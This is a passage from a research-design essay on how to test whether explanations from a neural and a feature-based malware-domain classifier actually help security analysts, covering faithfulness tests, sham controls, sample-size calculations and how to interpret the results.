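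The 2023 data should first be cleaned by merging Ud4 and Dmsniff into one class, since they are almost certainly the same algorithm. M-ResNet scored 16.5 points higher than EXPLAIN on Ud4, which adds about 0.15 points (16.5/107) to its average over 107 classes relative to EXPLAIN's, minus whatever EXPLAIN gained on Dmsniff by predicting that class instead.

Very small families should stay in the training data but not count towards the average. Two of them have only five known names each, and Drichel and Meyer's four-fold procedure left one test name per fold. If classifying that name correctly raises the family's F1 from 0 to 1, the average over 107 classes rises by 0.93 points, almost as much as the gap between the classifiers.

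A simple filter should remove invalid names before they reach either classifier, and the harmless names should come from more than one network. Filtering need not reduce accuracy much. When Drichel and Meyer restricted the data to valid names with different registered parts, M-ResNet's F1 on the family task fell only from 0.787 to 0.779. The names should keep their endings, which are real evidence of the family. The test names should be newer than the training names, and both teams should freeze their classifiers before anyone looks at the test results.

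The researchers also have to decide in advance the largest difference in accuracy that will count as equal. In 2023, the network scored 0.787 and the improved EXPLAIN 0.775, a gap of 0.012. They could not count as equal with a margin of 0.01. The gap is within a margin of 0.02, but an equivalence test also requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to fall within that margin.

Whether it would is a close call. M-ResNet's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.0055 over the four folds. If EXPLAIN's scores vary as much, and independently, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.0078 and, over four folds, a standard error of 0.0039. With so few folds, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.35 instead of 1.645, so the interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.021 and just misses. If hard folds lower both scores together, the true interval is narrower. But the folds share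 most of their training data, which makes this kind of interval too narrow. New test data and more training runs would settle the question better than refining this calculation.

The margin should depend on how a gap would affect analysts' decisions. If an analyst follows the classifier 96% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, each extra point of classifier accuracy raises the analyst's accuracy by 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76 points. A two-point gap would therefore shift the analyst's results by about 1.5 points, even if the explanations were equally good. A study designed to detect a five-point difference can tolerate that shift. A margin of 0.05 would be too wide, because the accuracy gap alone could produce most of the five points. This is only a rough guide, since F1 is not the same as accuracy, but it is a better reason to choose 0.02 than the fact that the current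 scores would fall within that margin.

The study should also publish the scores for each family. The 53-point improvement on Redyms accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.78 points that EXPLAIN gained from its repair, so a single family can create or remove much of a gap this size.

### Choosing the conditions

The study needs three classifiers: M-ResNet, EXPLAIN and a small glass-box model. EXPLAIN has named features but no readable rule, so without the glass-box model nobody could tell which of the two properties helps.

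A single decision tree could serve as the glass-box model. It needs at least 107 leaves, one for each class, and a tree seven questions deep can have up to 128. Some families follow simple rules. Qadars, for example, generates twelve letters or digits followed by .com, .net, .org or .top. However, Drichel and Meyer found that most of the families EXPLAIN confuses generate similar names, often with the same pattern, so the tree will probably be less accurate than the other two classifiers.

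The main test should use only cases for which all three classifiers predict the same family, including some for which all three are wrong. The apartment-price experiments used the same approach. With predictions matched, any difference in analysts' decisions has to come from the explanations, and a single prediction-only condition can serve all three classifiers. The main test leaves out names that only the network has learned to recognise, so a second, smaller test should compare the complete systems using each classifier's own predictions.

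The study design has eight conditions. In three, analysts see each classifier's best explanation: the path through the tree, a short list of EXPLAIN's features scored by TreeSHAP, and a character heatmap for M-ResNet. EXPLAIN's three overlapping length measures should appear as one line with their scores summed. In three more, the same method explains all the classifiers. It replaces each character of the name in turn, recomputes any features and colours the character by how much the prediction changed. The last two conditions are the prediction alone and a sham explanation.

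The shared method has to explain the same output for every classifier. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires this of the methods it compares on one model. Between a linear model and a neural network, it compares only the rankings of scores, not their sizes, because the two models' outputs are on different scales. EXPLAIN's vote shares and M-ResNet's probabilities are also on different scales, so the heatmaps should colour characters by rank.

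The displays should also look as similar as possible. In the first fraud experiment, Jesus and colleagues showed all three methods' explanations in one format, with plain-language feature names, readable units and the same two colours, so that differences in design would not affect the analysts' responses. A feature list and a heatmap cannot look identical, but they can highlight the same number of items.

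A sham explanation looks like a real one but carries no information about the prediction. It controls for the effect of simply having an explanation on the screen, which may slow people down, make them look again or give them confidence. Amarasinghe and colleagues used random features and irrelevant details, but their analysts seem to have noticed, which would make the sham a weak control. The analysts rated the quality of the information lower than when they had no explanation, although the purchase data on the screen were the same.

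Shuffling the scores, as Selbæk and Hammer did with their curves, would make a better sham. For a heatmap, a program can shuffle the real scores among the characters of mwkwhvkdpp.info, so that the name has as many dark and pale letters as before but their positions mean nothing. For EXPLAIN, the program can shuffle the scores among the features. Half of the sham cases should use heatmaps and half should use EXPLAIN. Because shams can mislead analysts, the researchers should use them only on past or artificial alerts and tell the analysts about them afterwards.

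Each pair of conditions answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Best explanation of EXPLAIN against best explanation of M-ResNet | Which classifier's explanations help analysts more, as a team would actually use them? |
| EXPLAIN against M-ResNet, both with the shared method | Does a difference remain when the method and display are the same? |
| Each best explanation against prediction only | Does the explanation help at all? |
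| Each best explanation against the sham | Does its content help, or only its presence? |
| Sham against prediction only | Does the mere presence of an explanation change decisions? |
| Glass-box model's own path against the shared method on the same model | Is an exact explanation better than an approximate one? |
| Glass-box model's path against EXPLAIN's feature list | Does a readable rule add anything to named features? |

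Before collecting data, the researchers should name the first three comparisons as the main ones for EXPLAIN and M-ResNet. Eight conditions give 28 possible pairs, and at a 5% error rate one or two would look significant by chance. None of these pairs measures the value of the classifier itself, which would require a ninth condition with no prediction.

### Testing faithfulness before recruiting anyone

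The faithfulness tests should come first, because they take only computing time and determine which explanation counts as each classifier's best. One test makes the same edits to the raw names for all three classifiers and scores each explanation on a scale set by the worst and best possible deletion orders.

Drichel and Meyer's work on the simpler detection task shows that editing inputs can test an explanation. Heatmaps of harmless names kept highlighting the prefix "www.", so the researchers added it to malicious names that the network had detected. On average, the network then classified 74% of 585,907 such names as harmless. This confirmed that the prefix influenced the network's decisions, consistent with the heatmaps. The same test would work just as well on a feature-based detector.

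A second test uses planted rules. Most data do not come with a known rule, but researchers can create one by writing their own domain generation algorithm. They could make two versions of an existing family's public code that differ in one respect, such as whether each name contains a single 7 or only letters. If a classifier can tell the two families apart, it must be using the 7 or something that follows from it, such as the share of digits. The researchers can confirm this by replacing the 7 with a letter and checking that the prediction switches. A faithful explanation should then rank the 7, or a feature that follows from it, near the top.

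Some hits would occur by chance. Three characters picked at random from a 15-character name include the 7 in 20% of cases. If four of EXPLAIN's 76 features depend on the digit, three features picked at random include at least one of them in 15% of cases. The researchers should therefore list the matching features beforehand and measure how far each explanation's hit rate exceeds its own chance level.

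The planted rules should include prefixes, endings, lengths, missing letters and counts of digits, with separate results for each, because some rules are easier to show in one form of explanation than in another. A heatmap can easily show a fixed prefix, such as the "xx" that begins every name of the real family Xxhex, but it cannot colour a letter that never appears. A feature list can include the absence of z. The comparison must exclude any rule that either classifier fails to learn, though the failure is worth reporting.

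Drichel and Meyer came across a natural version of this test. They trained the detector without the Mirai family, whose names end in .online, .support or .tech. The detector classified every .support name as harmless and every .tech name as malicious, although neither ending appeared in its training data. The heatmaps highlighted the "ch" in .tech. In the training data, 2,063 malicious names but only 51 harmless ones ended in .ch, the Swiss ending, which makes it believable that the detector relied on those two letters. With a planted rule, researchers could check such an explanation in every case.

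The researchers can also use the shams to check any score they plan to rely on. Real explanations should score better than shuffled ones, but infidelity, sparseness and complexity failed this check on tabular data. If no explanation of a classifier passes the faithfulness tests, the user study can still go ahead, but it can show only whether the display is useful.

### Testing analysts on right and wrong predictions

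Each case should show one computer's failed lookups and the family the classifiers predict, because operators should not act on a single name. The researchers know the right answer because they mix names from a chosen family into harmless traffic. Analysts accept the prediction, reject it or pass the case to a senior colleague. They should have their usual tools and a reference list of family patterns, because they need independent information to overrule a classifier.

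If the sample contained only correct predictions, participants could score well by accepting every one. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, a sample of 25 cases should include about five errors. Including many more would better measure how people handle errors, but the fraud experiments suggest that an unrealistic mix may change how people decide. The sample should exclude cases from families with identical names, because no explanation could help with them.

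The main outcome is the share of correct decisions. The researchers should also record the time per case and how often analysts follow the classifier when it is right and when it is wrong. Confidence ratings can be a secondary outcome at most, since in the second fraud experiment explanations made analysts more confident without measurably improving their decisions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest a further improvement. Their analysts received no feedback during the experiment, although they learn from feedback in their normal job. A future study could let people practise with each kind of explanation, tell them how they did, and count only the decisions they make afterwards.

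### How many analysts the study needs

Suppose analysts are right 75% of the time with one explanation and 80% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

independent decisions. The number falls with the square of the difference, so detecting a ten-point rise would take only about a quarter as many.

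Fifty decisions by one analyst are not independent, because a skilled analyst tends to get more of them right than an unskilled one. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between analysts. With $m$ decisions per analyst, the required number grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For $m = 50$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 3.45. Each condition then needs about 3,760 decisions, or 75 analysts. Giving each analyst more cases has diminishing returns: the study would still need 65 analysts per condition with 100 cases each, and 55 with unlimited cases. Eight separate groups of 75 would require 600 security analysts, which is hardly realistic.

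Jesus and colleagues calculated that 300 purchases would be enough for each explanation method, but their calculation was for a difference of 15 points and treated every purchase as independent. Each of their three analysts judged 100 of the 300. If each condition had used different analysts, a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same analyst would have made the 300 decisions equivalent to about 50 independent ones. But the same three people worked in every condition, which cancelled out much of the difference in their skill.

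The new study can use the same principle. In a within-person design, every analyst works under every condition, and the study compares each person with themselves. If $m$ is now the number of cases per condition, the total number of analysts is approximately

$$N = n\left[\frac{1-\rho}{m} + \rho\,(1-c)\right],$$

where $c$ is the correlation between an analyst's skill in one condition and in the other. If $c$ is 1, an analyst who is five points better than average in one condition is five points better in the other as well, and skill cancels completely. With 25 cases per condition, the study then needs about 42 analysts in total, compared with 150 for two separate groups. If some people benefit more from heatmaps and others from feature lists, $c$ is lower. At 0.8, the number rises to about 53.

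Correcting for three main comparisons adds about a third to the sample, which brings the total to 70 analysts. Each analyst would judge 200 cases, 25 under each of the eight conditions. At a minute per case, this would take three hours and 20 minutes, so it should be split over at least two sessions. Recruiting 70 analysts is hard but possible, as the phishing trial with 167 shows. The values of $\rho$ and $c$ are assumptions, and a pilot study should estimate them before the researchers set the sample size.

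Seventy analysts would also make 350 decisions per condition on cases where the classifier is wrong. For a single comparison, that is just enough to detect a fall from 40% to 30% in how often they follow a wrong prediction. A fall of five points could easily go unnoticed.

When people work under several conditions, experience with one explanation can affect how they use the next. Random order spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it, although Bell and colleagues write that showing their two models in random order eliminated any learning effect. An analyst who has just seen 25 scrambled heatmaps may well ignore the 25 real ones that follow, which would make real explanations look less useful than they are. Presenting each condition as a different assistant, with its own name, might limit this. The researchers should also check whether results from each person's first condition are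 similar, although that comparison is between people and much less precise.

The cases should rotate as well, so that each one appears under every condition for different analysts. Otherwise a few easy alerts could make one kind of explanation look good. The statistical analysis has to allow for differences between cases as well as between analysts.

### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the classifiers have passed the accuracy test and that their explanations have passed the faithfulness tests.

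| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| EXPLAIN's explanations help more than M-ResNet's, both with the best method for each and with the shared one | For this task and these analysts, the feature-based classifier is more explainable, and the display is not the only reason. |
| EXPLAIN's explanations help more only with the best method for each | Named features may simply make a better display, or the shared method may hide a real advantage. |
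| The glass-box model's explanations help more than EXPLAIN's, and EXPLAIN's help as much as M-ResNet's | A readable rule helps. Named features without one do not. |
| M-ResNet's explanations help more | The usual reputation of the two kinds of classifier is wrong for this task. |
| All three help equally | Explainability to analysts is no reason to prefer one. Accuracy, cost and ease of repair can decide. |
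| Real and sham explanations help equally | Analysts benefit from a prompt to look again, and a cheaper prompt might do as well. |
| Analysts follow the classifier more often whether it is right or wrong | The explanation persuades people without helping them find errors. |

The word "equally" again requires an equivalence test, this time on analysts' decisions. With a five-point margin, 70 analysts would be enough for one such test if the true difference is zero.

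After the second result, the obvious next step is to explain the network in EXPLAIN's terms. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) did something similar for a network that grades writing. It trained random forests to predict the network's scores from observable features of the texts, then used SHAP to explain the forests. The forests reproduced 81–95% of the variation in the network's scores on new texts. The same method would give M-ResNet a list of features in the same vocabulary as EXPLAIN's. If analysts did equally well with both lists, named features would be the reason for EXPLAIN's advantage, and an operator could get that advantage while keeping the network. The explanation would still describe the substitute forest rather than the network, so it would need the same faithfulness tests as any other.

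An explanation can be faithful without helping the analysts who use it. Suppose M-ResNet's heatmaps highlight nearly all the planted clues, yet analysts decide no better with them than with the prediction alone, perhaps because the highlighted letters are scattered and mean nothing to a person. The heatmaps would still be worth keeping for developers, who used them to find EXPLAIN's missing hyphen feature. But there would be no reason to show them to analysts, especially if reading them takes ten seconds per alert. Calling the classifier "explainable" would be accurate for developers but misleading for analysts.

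The reverse result, useful but unfaithful, is more awkward. EXPLAIN's feature list might miss most of the planted clues and still help analysts more than the sham does. The list may be drawing their attention to things worth checking, or it may happen to look odd when the classifier is wrong, like the hypothetical system that highlights punctuation marks. An operator could reasonably use such a list as an aid, but should not cite it as the reason for a decision, and a developer should not rely on it to repair the classifier. The operator would also have to test the list again after every update, because nothing ties its benefit to what the classifier computes. The result would not show that EXPLAIN is more explainable than M-ResNet, because the list that helped the analysts would not accurately describe EXPLAIN.
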